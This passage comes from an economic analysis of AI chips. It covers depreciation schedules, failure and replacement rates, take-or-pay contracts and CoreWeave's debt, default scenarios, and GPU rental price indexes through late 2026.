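| Amazon | 6 years, 5 for some equipment | 5 to 6 years in January 2024, then some back to 5 in January 2025 | 2025 net income $1.0 billion lower |
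| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Most equipment to 5.5 years in January 2025 | 2025 net income $2.59 billion higher |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 years | None in the latest report | – |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | 4 to 6 years in July 2022 | – |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | 5 to 6 years in January 2023 | 2023 expenses $20 million lower |

Amazon had been lengthening its depreciation schedule since 2020, when it went from three years to four, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). It then shortened the schedule for some equipment because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. Meta lengthened its schedule on the same day. Microsoft, unlike Amazon, had cited technical progress as a reason to lengthen its schedule. In a 2022 explanation quoted by Hudson Labs, it said that better software had made its servers more efficient to operate and that technology had advanced.

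### Burry's charge and the companies' replies

Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, calls these long schedules "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimates that they could understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, or about $59 billion a year. He argues that Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, which shortens the time older chips can earn good money (Duprey, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, 2026). Similarly, bitcoin miners depreciated their machines over five years, but more efficient models made each machine uneconomic after about 16 months (DSHR's Blog, *Depreciation*, 2025).

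Nvidia and its customers reply that old chips are still in heavy use. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said in November 2025 that A100s, the generation before the H100, were still running at full utilization six years after Nvidia shipped them. Blockworks' *Friday charts* reads this as an answer to Burry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer.

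Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor, doesn't think that a working chip has necessarily kept its value. A chip can be in use all day and still rent for too little to cover its purchase price. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) also notes that American accounting rules require a write-down only when the undiscounted cash a company expects from an asset falls below its book value. Companies usually apply this test to groups of assets, so a chip's book value can stay above its market value for a long time.

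### What rents and resale prices imply

Zeoli estimated that an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, assuming it was rented 70 percent of the time and cost $0.40 an hour to run. If it earns about $12,000 in each of the next three years, as Zeoli expects, it will make $101,000 in all, half of it in the first two years. Its book value after three years is $20,000, well below the $36,000 it would still earn, so six years was not too long a depreciation period for this chip.

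Spreading the cost evenly is harder to defend. The yearly charge of $6,667 equals 21 percent of the cash the chip brings in during the first year and 56 percent in the sixth, which makes early profits look better than later ones. A method that charges more in the early years would have charged $11,400 in the first. So Burry has a point about the timing of profits, even if a six-year life is about right. But "fraud" seems the wrong word, since companies publish the useful lives they assume and the effects of major changes to them.

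Later buyers had thinner margins. In October 2025, one-year H100 contracts fell to $1.70 an hour. At that rent, a $40,000 chip earns about $8,000 a year after running costs, which is only slightly more than its annual depreciation, before interest. Rents recovered in 2026, which surprised most observers, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

In an October 2026 comparison, Sternstein (2026) drew a straight line for each chip model from its earlier rent down to zero over six years, and found that every model was renting for 9 to 143 percent above its line. The comparison appeared in *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter of the venture capital firm a16z, and used prices from Ornn, a company that publishes data on chip rents. Sternstein also notes that A100s and H100s had spent more time below their lines than above them, and that prices began to rise sharply only in April 2026.

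The result depends on where the line starts. The A100 came out in 2020, so a six-year line from its launch would have reached zero by mid-2026, and Sternstein must have started later. For the H100, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives an average rent of $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023. A six-year line from there would have fallen to $3.31 by October 2026, and one from the $3.60 of early 2025 would have fallen to about $2.60. Actual rentals were between the two, averaging $2.74 on October 16, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These figures mix two indexes, so the gaps are approximate.

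Rents that follow a straight line also don't support straight-line book values. A chip is worth the rent it has still to earn. If its rent falls steadily to zero over six years, its value after t years, leaving out running costs and interest, is

value(t) = (1 − t/6)² × original value

After three years the chip is worth a quarter of its original value, but its book value is still half the purchase price. Market value would match book value throughout only if rent stayed constant for six years. After three years, that rent would be 100 percent above Sternstein's line. A rent 9 percent above the line is therefore weak evidence for the companies' book values, unless the chip was very profitable at the start, as Zeoli's was.

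Resale prices would be a more direct test, but the market for used AI chips is thin. An index from the vendor Barkr rose from 100 in July 2024 to 118.2 in March 2026. Under six-year straight-line depreciation, a chip's value would have fallen by 28 percent over those 20 months. But the index adjusts for quality, so it may not show how much value a particular chip lost as it aged. It also rose while H100 rental prices were 60 to 70 percent below their 2024 peak, so a shortage of used chips may explain part of the increase.

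### How often chips fail

The usual evidence that AI chips have a short physical life is Meta's training run for Llama 3. In 54 days on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or their memory stopped the run 220 times, or about nine stoppages a year for every 100 chips. But most memory errors require only a restart, so the rate of stoppages is a poor guide to how many chips Meta had to replace.

Replacement rates are far lower. The Delta cluster at NCSA, an American supercomputing center, ran 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. Its operators replaced four A100s and two H100s, which Zeoli converts to annual rates of 0.36 percent and 0.82 percent. With only two replacements, the true H100 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 3 percent. Oak Ridge National Laboratory kept 27,756 older V100 chips more than 80 percent busy for five and a half years, and only 0.4 percent of them ever had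 a double-bit error, a serious memory fault.

At 0.82 percent a year, the imaginary lab would lose about 1,600 of its 200,000 chips in the first year and still have 96 percent after five years. Even if every interruption in Meta's run had destroyed a chip, 62 percent would survive five years. Cloud companies have kept chips for longer than six years. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* puts the service life of Microsoft's retired models at seven to nine years, and Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, about nine years after their launch.

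These companies retired the chips for reasons other than failure. Software support can end while chips still work, as it did in August 2025, when a new version of Nvidia's programming tools dropped support for the V100's generation. A successor method would probably need new software, and its developers might not bother to write it for hardware that old.

It is less clear whether chips last longer switched off. When bijowo1676 asked on Hacker News whether chips wear out at all, another commenter replied that the main aging processes speed up exponentially with temperature, and guessed that between 2 and 10 percent of chips would fail within two or three years at the 90 to 100 degrees Celsius of a busy data center. That is much higher than the rates at Delta, and an anonymous comment is weak evidence. But the physics suggests that a cold chip with no current in it should age more slowly, at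 least if its owner keeps out damp and maintains the cooling system. Repeatedly switching chips on and off could damage them, because heating and cooling strain the solder joints.

Switching chips off would have little benefit. If about 1 percent of running chips fail each year, switching them off can prevent at most those failures, and the chips would become outdated just as quickly.

### When a working chip stops paying

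An owner who has already bought a chip should ignore its purchase price when deciding whether to run it. Running it pays as long as

rent > electricity + other running costs + value of the power to another user

with everything measured per hour. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 1.4 kilowatts or so that an H100 and its supporting equipment draw cost 11 cents an hour, or 4 percent of the $2.74 rent.

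This is why the bitcoin comparison is misleading. Electricity takes up much of a mining machine's revenue, so a more efficient competitor can quickly make it unprofitable. If electricity were the only cost of running an H100, its rent would have to fall by 96 percent before the owner switched it off.

Staff, repairs and space cost more than electricity. For an A100, Zeoli puts electricity at $0.05 an hour and colocation (space in someone else's data center) at $0.36. Electricity and space for an H100 would together cost $0.47 an hour if its space cost the same as an A100's, or about $0.90 if the cost of space rose in proportion to power. The owner pays for space even when the chip isn't rented, so if it is rented 70 percent of the time, the owner must charge between about $0.62 and $1.24 per rented hour to cover these costs. Chip owners who also own the building can charge less, because switching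 off chips wouldn't recover what they spent on it.

The A100 shows how long it might take to reach that point. Amazon rented it for $4.10 an hour in 2020, and six years later it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a decline of about 18 percent a year. If H100 rents fell at the same rate from $2.74, they would reach $1.24 after four years and $0.62 after seven and a half. An H100 bought in 2023 would then have an economic life of 7 to 10 years, similar to the ages at which cloud companies have retired older chips.

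Some customers are planning on similarly long lives. CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s in August 2026 that runs until 2029. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that a five-year A100 lease would cost 80 percent as much per hour as a one-month lease, even though the chip would be more than 11 years old by the end of the lease. For the H100, the figure is 60 percent. These are analysts' estimates, and nobody has to trade at them. Ornn also calculates that the A100 can run one open model more cheaply than the H100, though the measurements for the two chips come from different software setups.

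An owner may go on running chips that were a bad investment. Depreciation on a $40,000 H100 adds about $1.09 to the cost of each rented hour. If the rent covers running costs but not this $1.09, the owner reports a loss on the chip but would lose more by switching it off. A stall could therefore wipe out chip owners' profits without taking much hardware out of use. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) similarly argues that owners rarely move an installed rack, so when a lease ends, the lowest rent they will accept depends on how bad it would be to leave the rack idle.

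Limited power can make it profitable to replace a chip earlier. By Epoch AI's figures, the power that runs one H100 can provide about 1.76 times as much computing with GB200s. If computing rents for $2.74 per H100e-hour on either chip, switching adds $2.08 in revenue per rented hour, or about $12,800 a year if the chips are rented 70 percent of the time. New hardware for that much power costs about $43,600, which is $7,300 a year over six years or $14,500 a year over three, before interest. An owner who expects the new chips to last six years therefore gains by replacing an H100 even if it rents for 24 times its electricity cost, but one who expects only three years would do better to keep it.

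A stall would tend to keep old chips in place for longer, as long as rents stayed above running costs. If rents halved, the additional revenue from replacing them would fall to about $6,400 a year, too little to pay for the new hardware even over six years. Weak demand would probably also leave some power unused, so new chips wouldn't need the old ones' power connection. The newer racks may also need different cooling.

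### How an installed fleet ages

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If the world's stock keeps tripling each year, those chips will make up a third of it at the end of 2026, a ninth at the end of 2027 and a twenty-seventh at the end of 2028. They would matter little beside the new chips, even though they would hardly have changed. A developer with a successor to pretraining would probably train on newer hardware and use the old chips for inference.

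If deliveries stop, the chips from before 2026 remain nearly all of the stock, and failures barely reduce it. But deliveries can continue for some time after orders stop. If a company with eight units on order for every one in operation stops ordering but accepts the whole backlog, its existing chips will make up only a ninth of its fleet two years later, or a fifth if it cancels half of the backlog.

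A halt in orders would also shrink reported margins as the fleet aged, even if each chip earned the same rent at each age as before. Zeoli calculates that when a fleet grows by 50 percent a year, 61 percent of its chips are no more than two years old, and straight-line depreciation equals 31 percent of the cash the fleet earns. In a fleet that has stopped growing and has an even mix of ages, only a third of the chips are that young, and depreciation equals 40 percent of the cash earned.

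The imaginary lab's overhang would last much longer than its profit margin. The overhang starts at 1.00 with all the lab's chips counted. If 0.82 percent of the chips failed each year, the lab would have about 193,500 chips and an overhang of 0.99 after four years. If 9 percent failed each year, the overhang would be 0.84 after four years, still enough for a run nearly seven times as large as the largest earlier one.

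Retiring chips early doesn't necessarily reduce the overhang either. If the lab replaced all its H100s with GB200s on the same power supply, the overhang would rise to about 1.25, though the lab would have to pay for the new chips and wait for them to arrive. The buildings can outlast several generations of chips. Microsoft now expects its data centers and offices to last 25 years, up from 15, according to CFO Dive. A lab whose chips had become too old for a new method could still have a site and a power connection ready for new ones, and would avoid the longest part of the wait.

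## Do contracts and debt keep AI chips in use?

An owner gains by running a chip whenever its rent exceeds its running costs. But a cloud company's chips usually also involve a customer who has promised to pay for them and a lender who put up most of the purchase price. These obligations give the owner good reason to keep the chips installed and working. They do less to ensure that the chips are used, because the customer owes the same amount whether or not it uses them.

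### From purchase to repayment

Suppose a lab wants to rent 10,000 H100s for four years. A cloud company offers them at $2 per chip-hour under a take-or-pay contract, which means the lab pays for every hour even if it runs nothing. That comes to about $175 million a year.

The chips cost $400 million at $40,000 each. With the lab's signature in hand, the cloud company borrows 80 percent of this, or $320 million, at 9 percent interest and puts in $80 million of its own. It agrees to repay the loan in equal yearly amounts over the life of the contract, and the lender can take the chips if it doesn't. If electricity and space cost $0.70 per chip-hour, each year looks like this:

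| Each year | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Payments from the lab | 175 |
| Electricity and space | −61 |
| Interest and loan repayment | −99 |
| Left for the cloud company | 15 |

After four years, the lender has all its money back. The cloud company has kept about $60 million, which is less than it put in, so it makes a profit only if it can still rent out or sell the chips. These figures stay the same even if the lab loses interest in large training runs after the first year.

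### CoreWeave's loans

CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes the same arrangement on a much larger scale. Its committed contracts usually run for one to six years and typically require payment "regardless of the level of utilization". Customers often prepay part of the price and generally have no right to a refund unless CoreWeave seriously breaches the contract or becomes insolvent. According to *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, such contracts brought in 98 percent of the company's revenue in 2025.

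CoreWeave puts the chips for each large loan in a separate subsidiary, and the lenders have first claim on the subsidiary's shares and nearly everything it owns. Customer payments go first to operating expenses and fees, then to the lenders, and then to CoreWeave for general use. Lenders have good reason to let operating expenses come first, since customers can claim credits if the capacity isn't available. CoreWeave also guarantees these loans, so a failure in one subsidiary could affect the whole company.

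| Date of loan | Maximum amount | Interest | Final repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | $2.3 billion | 15% | March 2028 |
| May 2024 | $7.6 billion | 10% | August 2030 |
| July 2025 | $2.6 billion | 9% | August 2030 |
| September 2025 | $3.0 billion | 9% | December 2030 |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | SOFR + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed | March 2032 |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 5.50 points | After about five years |

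SOFR is a benchmark for overnight loans in dollars. The March 2026 loan was the first backed by AI hardware and a customer contract to get an investment-grade rating, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026). The August loan cost 3.25 points more and was rated below investment grade. CoreWeave says its earlier loans of this kind had customer contracts that lasted until the debt was due, while the contracts behind the August loan average about three years. In the last two years of the August loan, the lenders depend on CoreWeave renewing those contracts or finding new customers.

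If the cloud company in the example had a five-year loan but only a three-year contract, it would still owe $145 million when the contract ended. It would then need to earn $1.64 an hour from every chip to cover running costs and repayments. H100s rented for an average of $2.74 an hour in October 2026, so rents would have to fall by 40 percent before the company could not cover these expenses, or by less if some of the chips were not rented.

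CoreWeave's finances have less room for error. In 2025 it paid $4.4 billion in principal and interest, while its operations brought in about $3.9 billion before interest. It borrowed more and issued new shares to cover the difference and pay for all its new hardware. Its debt grew from $21.6 billion at the end of 2025 to about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). CoreWeave can get into trouble even if every customer pays on time, because it depends on lenders to keep lending.

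### Who bears the loss if demand falls

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer bears the first losses because it must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. That protects CoreWeave well when the customer is Microsoft, which provided 67 percent of its revenue in 2025, or Meta, which has committed up to $14.2 billion through 2031. OpenAI is a riskier customer because it depends much more on investors' money. *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated* reports that OpenAI committed up to $11.9 billion through October 2030 and, under a second agreement, up to $6.5 billion through May 2031.

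OpenAI's contract with Oracle is far larger. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power over about five years, starting in 2027. That averages $60 billion a year, more than the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on compute from all suppliers for 2026. If a stall left OpenAI unable to pay, Oracle and its lenders would bear the loss on whatever Oracle had already built. If the stall came before 2027, the two companies could shrink the contract before it started, and Oracle might prefer a smaller contract to a bankrupt customer.

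Under a $6.3 billion agreement that runs until April 2032, Nvidia must pay for capacity that CoreWeave's other customers don't take, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. The agreement helps CoreWeave borrow, but Nvidia would have to pay just when demand for its own chips was weak.

Meta made a different kind of promise to investors in its Hyperion campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 it set up a joint venture for the campus, which was expected to cost $27 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80 percent of the venture. Meta leases the campus for an initial four years and can extend the lease. Investors would not normally put up that much for a building whose only tenant can leave after four years, so Meta added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed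 amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the agreed amount is $20 billion, the cap is $10 billion and the campus turns out to be worth $6 billion. Of the $14 billion shortfall, Meta pays $10 billion and the investors lose the other $4 billion. The guarantee gives Meta a reason to stay, or at least to help find another tenant, because every dollar added to the campus's value can reduce what Meta owes. But the $27 billion covers buildings, power and cooling, not chips. Meta could pay the investors, take its chips elsewhere and leave the buildings empty.

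Large technology companies sometimes also guarantee the resale value of chips. TradeIdea's *The GPU Debt Trap* (2026) points out that if chips lose value faster than expected, the guarantor owes more at the same time as the lender's collateral shrinks. A pretraining stall would affect many loans this way at once, because similar chips secure them all.

### When paid-for chips sit idle

Suppose pretraining stalls and the lab has no training run for the 10,000 chips in the example. It owes $175 million a year whatever it does, so its choice depends only on the extra income and extra costs of each option.

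Suppose rents have fallen to $1.20 an hour. The lab could sublet the chips 70 percent of the time and spend $5 million a year finding and supporting tenants. Or it could spend another $20 million on researchers and run experiments that it values at $60 million.

| Choice | Extra income or value | Extra cost | Gain over idling | Net loss for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chips idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | $175 million |
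| Run experiments | $60 million | $20 million | $40 million | $135 million |
| Sublet | $74 million | $5 million | $69 million | $107 million |

Subletting gains the lab about $6,900 a year per chip, more than experiments would in this example, but the lab would probably do some of both. It should keep chips for experiments worth more than that after staff costs and sublet the rest. Leaving chips idle makes sense only if nobody will pay more than it costs to host a tenant and no experiment is worth the researchers' time.

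So far this supports the claim that contracts keep chips from sitting idle, but in practice the lab may not have all three choices. The contract may forbid subletting, and the most likely tenants may be the lab's competitors. Hiring researchers and preparing good experiments can take months. If many labs try to sublet at the same time, rents will fall further.

The cloud company has little reason to help keep the chips in use, because the lab must pay under a take-or-pay contract even if they sit idle. The cloud company also pays for the electricity in this example, so it could save up to 11 cents per chip-hour, or nearly $10 million a year, if the lab left all 10,000 chips idle. Without the contract, it would have to lower its price until someone used the chips. A take-or-pay contract can therefore make idleness more likely.

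One remedy is to let the cloud company resell capacity the customer doesn't need and share the proceeds. CoreWeave's annual report lists such resales among the things that could reduce what customers owe, so the company has this right for some of its committed capacity. The report doesn't give a separate figure for these resales, so it is hard to know how much idle capacity CoreWeave could fill this way.

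Customers of ordinary cloud services already leave paid-for chips idle. Amazon charges for reserved capacity whether or not the customer uses it, and lists the unused part on a separate line of the bill. Rojas (2026), in *A single idle cloud server racks up almost $4,000*, calculates that an idle eight-chip server at $55 an hour costs nearly $4,000 over a long weekend. When several teams share a reservation, the team that owns it pays for the idle time by default. The other teams pay only for what they use, so they have little reason to give notice when they stop needing the chips. Rojas' example is a calculation from list prices, so it doesn't show how common idle reservations are.

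Debt puts more direct pressure on the owner. An owner with a payment due next month may have to accept a low rent that a debt-free owner could turn down while waiting for a better one. This matters mostly for chips without a take-or-pay customer, because such a customer pays even when the chips are idle.

Loan terms can also keep chips out of use. When the first contracts for the capacity behind its August loan end, CoreWeave may offer that capacity to new customers, but only to those that meet criteria in the loan agreement. These criteria protect the lender against weak customers. In a stall, when strong customers are hard to find, the criteria could delay a rental that would more than cover the running costs.

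### What happens in a default

A cloud company can default while all its chips are in use. Suppose the lab in the example goes bankrupt soon after the contract begins, and the cloud company finds new customers for all 10,000 chips at $1.50 an hour each. After running costs, it has $70 million a year to pay the lender, but it owes $99 million.

The lender would probably try to renegotiate first. If it kept the interest rate at 9 percent and accepted $70 million a year, it would be repaid in full in a little over six years instead of four. It would be relying on the chips still renting for $1.50 in their sixth year. Even a lender that doubts this may prefer to wait if the alternative is to sell thousands of chips in a falling market.

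If talks fail, the lender can take the collateral. CoreWeave's lender could take over the shares of the subsidiary that owns the chips without shutting down the chips. The lenders behind a $5 billion loan to xAI have a similar right, according to *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026). In a default, they can take over Colossus, the cluster that SpaceX now rents to Anthropic, and rent it out until they are repaid.

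McNulty doubts that lenders would want to do this. A cluster's value depends on how well it is running and on whether the people who know its faults are still there, and lenders can see little of either. They may also have no building to run the chips in. CoreWeave leased all its data centers at the end of 2025, so a lender who took its chips would have to keep paying a landlord or reach an agreement with one. Chips could therefore sit idle for a time because nobody was able to run them, even if chip rents were well above running costs.

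The lender could instead sell the chips at a discount. Suppose a buyer pays $10,000 per chip, a quarter of the original price, and plans to use the chips for four more years. That adds about $0.29 to the cost of each hour, compared with the $1.13 an hour that the old owner owed its lender. The new owner breaks even at about $1 an hour before interest, while the old owner needed $1.83. A bankruptcy can therefore make it easier to keep the chips in use, because someone else has already taken the loss.

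The buyer would need cash at a time when other cloud companies were also in trouble. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta are the obvious candidates because they pay for data centers out of operating cash (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). But in a stall they would have surplus chips of their own, so they might buy only at very low prices. If nobody offered enough, the lenders could end up running the clusters, probably through a hired operator.

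When chips change owners, the world's stock stays the same, but the buyer's overhang can increase. If the imaginary lab with 200,000 chips bought a bankrupt competitor's site of the same size, its overhang would rise from 1.00 to 1.30, provided it could connect the two sites for one training run.

Bankruptcy is much more likely to cancel planned capacity than to shut down capacity already running. CoreWeave had more than 4.6 GW of power under contract in the fall of 2026 but only about 1.7 GW in operation. At the end of 2025 it had also signed leases worth $38.5 billion that had not yet begun. If the company failed, a buyer would have good reason to keep the running clusters and try to get out of the other commitments.

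### The fiber-optic glut after 2000

Telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s than their customers needed, much of it with borrowed money. Global Crossing, which owned a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, listing $22.4 billion in assets. Singapore Technologies Telemedia later bought 61.5 percent of the reorganized company for $250 million. The cables kept carrying traffic under the new owner.

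The fiber glut suggests that bankruptcy mostly moves installed hardware to new owners, but the hardware may still sit idle. Much of the new fiber stayed unused for years, even after its owners had gone bankrupt and the price of bandwidth had collapsed. Using it required expensive equipment at both ends, and there wasn't enough traffic to cover the cost.

An installed AI chip needs much less further spending than dark fiber did before someone can use it, so low prices should bring idle chips into use faster. But idle chips become outdated, whereas unused fiber stays useful because it lasts for decades and newer equipment can send more data through the same strand.

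### Lending conditions in late 2026

By the fall of 2026, lenders had become wary of cloud companies' general corporate debt but would still lend against good customer contracts. CoreWeave had sold unsecured notes at 9 to 9.25 percent in 2025. In November 2026, its finance chief said it did not plan to issue more at the parent company through 2027 at current yields. Dina reports that CoreWeave expected to pay 7 to 7.5 percent on a new loan tied to customer contracts, about half the yield on its existing junk bonds. The loan should also get an investment-grade rating.

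The gap suggests that lenders trust the customers' promises more than they trust CoreWeave or the resale value of its chips. In August, Nvidia announced a plan with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to mobilize $500 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). These were agreements in principle, and the money would come over time (Makhana Mornings, *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?*, 2026). Banks and investors valued the chips and the infrastructure around them lower than Nvidia did, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). A Federal Reserve rate increase added to the pressure, according to The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?*.

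Low rents can't explain this caution. CoreWeave's managers said that prices for its older chips, the A100 and H100 generations, were 30 to 50 percent higher in the third quarter than in the second. Global Data Center Hub regards part of this increase as scarcity pricing that will end when supply catches up. A lender with a five-year loan has to worry about rents after the shortage ends, and it would have the same worry if pretraining stalled.

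Customers have begun to finance CoreWeave in place of lenders. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the three months after its November report, including more than $3 billion for infrastructure already in operation. Prepayments are probably cheaper for CoreWeave than its debt, which costs 7.9 percent on average. But customers pay in advance because they fear they won't get chips otherwise, and they would lose that reason if a stall ended the shortage. CoreWeave could then lose prepayments and new loans at the same time.

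Tighter lending mainly reduces purchases of new chips. In the example, a lender who advances 80 percent of the price lets the cloud company buy 10,000 chips with $80 million of its own money. If the lender advanced only 50 percent, the same $80 million would buy 4,000. The chips already in data centers would stay there, and their owners would have less money to replace them.

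## How can outsiders tell whether AI capacity is idle?

Outsiders can look mainly at chip rental prices, company earnings and power data, but none of these measures how much work the chips do. Rental prices show how hard it is to get one more chip, earnings show how much capacity customers have paid for, and power data show roughly how much equipment is switched on. A cloud company's sales can hold steady while some of its chips sit idle, because customers with take-or-pay contracts also pay for chips they don't use.

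Suppose the imaginary lab rents its 200,000 chips from a cloud company and, after a stall, leaves half of them idle. The cloud company's revenue doesn't change, and neither do chip rental prices unless the lab tries to sublet the chips. The site uses less electricity, but the lab, the cloud company and the utility have little reason to publish the meter readings.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI computing capacity was scarce but that the shortage had begun to ease. Chip rental prices fell in November after rising for most of the year, but stayed far above the cost of running a chip.

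### Why rental prices disagree

Indexes of AI chip rents can differ by nearly a third for the same chip in the same week, partly because some track asking prices and others track completed deals. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes reports an H100 price of $2.74 an hour in an index of completed rentals and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates from 34 providers. The index of completed rentals gives more weight to the largest deals, where discounts are probably biggest.

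List prices can also stay the same when market prices change. TrendForce, a market research firm, cited a 2025 Financial Times report that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had kept their rates largely unchanged while smaller competitors cut theirs. An average of list prices can therefore fall just because more small companies have entered the market.

Comparing rents across contract lengths can also show whether the market expects a shortage to last. According to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, the data company Silicon Data found that the short-term rent of a B200, a chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, rose 28 percent between May and November. Rents on 12-month and 24-month contracts rose 22 and 14 percent. A two-year rent should be close to the average short-term rent expected over those two years. If people expected the 28 percent increase to shrink steadily to zero over 24 months,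 it would average 21 percent over the first year and 14 percent over both years, almost exactly the increases Silicon Data found. On this simple reading, customers and cloud companies expected the shortage to end.

Short-term rents can swing widely on little news because few chips trade on short contracts. For most of 2026, AI labs and the largest cloud companies took nearly all new capacity on contracts of up to five years, according to SemiAnalysis data in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For example, if customers take 95 of every 100 new chips on long contracts, five are left for the short-term market. If one customer then backs out and two more chips reach that market, supply there rises by 40 percent, although the total number of chips hasn't changed.

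Most published rents also come from neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, because the largest cloud companies do more of their business on long contracts. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, gives this as a reason why indexes differ. The indexes now include one from S&P's Platts. The November figures from Ornn below come from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a post on a Chinese investors' forum.

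| Chip | Hourly price | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.74 | October 16 | Completed rentals at neoclouds |
| H100 | $3.53 | October 12–18 | Median advertised rate |
| H200 | $6.53 | November 24 | Completed rentals, Ornn |
| B200 | $9.07 | November 24 | Completed rentals, Ornn |
| B200 | $8.24 | Early December | Platts index |
| B200 | $6.62 | Early December | SemiAnalysis index |
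| B300 | $10.87 | November 24 | Completed rentals, Ornn |

Part of the gap between the H100 and H200 rents probably comes from the indexes rather than the chips. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 and has more memory, but its rent here is 2.4 times as high. The extra memory is valuable for inference, but probably not by that much. The H100 figure is more than five weeks older, and EconoTimes doesn't name the index behind it. Ornn's prices also run high. Its B200 rate in early December was $8.92, 35 percent above SemiAnalysis's. Comparing a chip's rent with earlier rents in the same index is safer than comparing two chips across indexes.

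### How rents rose

Ornn's hourly rate for a B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, notes that the jumps came around the release of major models such as GPT-5.5, whose longer context needs more memory. But labs release models so often that many price jumps would fall near a release by chance. *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%* gives a smaller rise for Blackwell chips, from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. CoreWeave meanwhile raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three, which would have left even fewer chips for short-term customers.

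In July, a strategist at BCA Research noted that rents for older chips had slipped while rents for new ones held. She saw this as an early warning and took it to mean that large customers were waiting for newer hardware and small businesses were cutting their budgets (高雅, 2026, *AI周期走到“加时赛”，值得关注的四个资本开支泡沫预警信号*). The warning was premature at best, since CoreWeave's prices for older chips were 30 to 50 percent higher in the third quarter than in the second.

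Rents then began the steepest part of their autumn rise. On Ornn's index, the B200's rent climbed from about $6.13 in late August to about $9.95 on November 8. Over the three months to early December, it rose 40 percent on Ornn's index but 20 percent on SemiAnalysis's.

### What happened in November

Ornn's B300 rate peaked in mid-October and had fallen 24 percent by November 24. The B200 rate fell 8.8 percent from its November 8 peak, and the H200 rate fell 16 percent from its November 11 peak. That week SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs of a broader cooldown, citing price cuts by SpaceX.

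Other reports of slack soon followed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply", meaning servers that sellers couldn't find customers for. Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to but no longer needed. These attempts are direct evidence of paid-for capacity without a use, though the brokers' accounts don't show how many chips are involved.

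Estimates of how far chip rents have fallen range from 10 to 40 percent. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026) cites The Information's finding that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30 to 40 percent within weeks. Eugene Cheah, who runs the startup Featherless AI, said he had signed leases of three to five years for B200s and B300s at 20 percent below October's average. SemiAnalysis then reported on December 4 that contract rents for the B300, and for the GB300 version that Nvidia sells in racks with its own CPUs, had fallen 10 percent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts.

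These numbers can all be right. If rents held steady for the first 22 days of November and then dropped 35 percent, the average for the month would fall by only about 9 percent, but a customer signing a lease in the last week would see nearly the whole drop. It is unclear whether SemiAnalysis averages over the month, and the reports may also cover different customers.

SemiAnalysis attributes the fall in rents to new supply and says demand is still strong. By its account, Nvidia and several partners are bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts that it plans to offer on short terms. Another 300 megawatts became available when a new American rule stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. 财联社 also cites weaker demand, saying that higher interest rates and construction delays had made AI companies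 more cautious about new capacity. The American rule can't fully explain the fall, because B300 rents peaked about a month before it came in.

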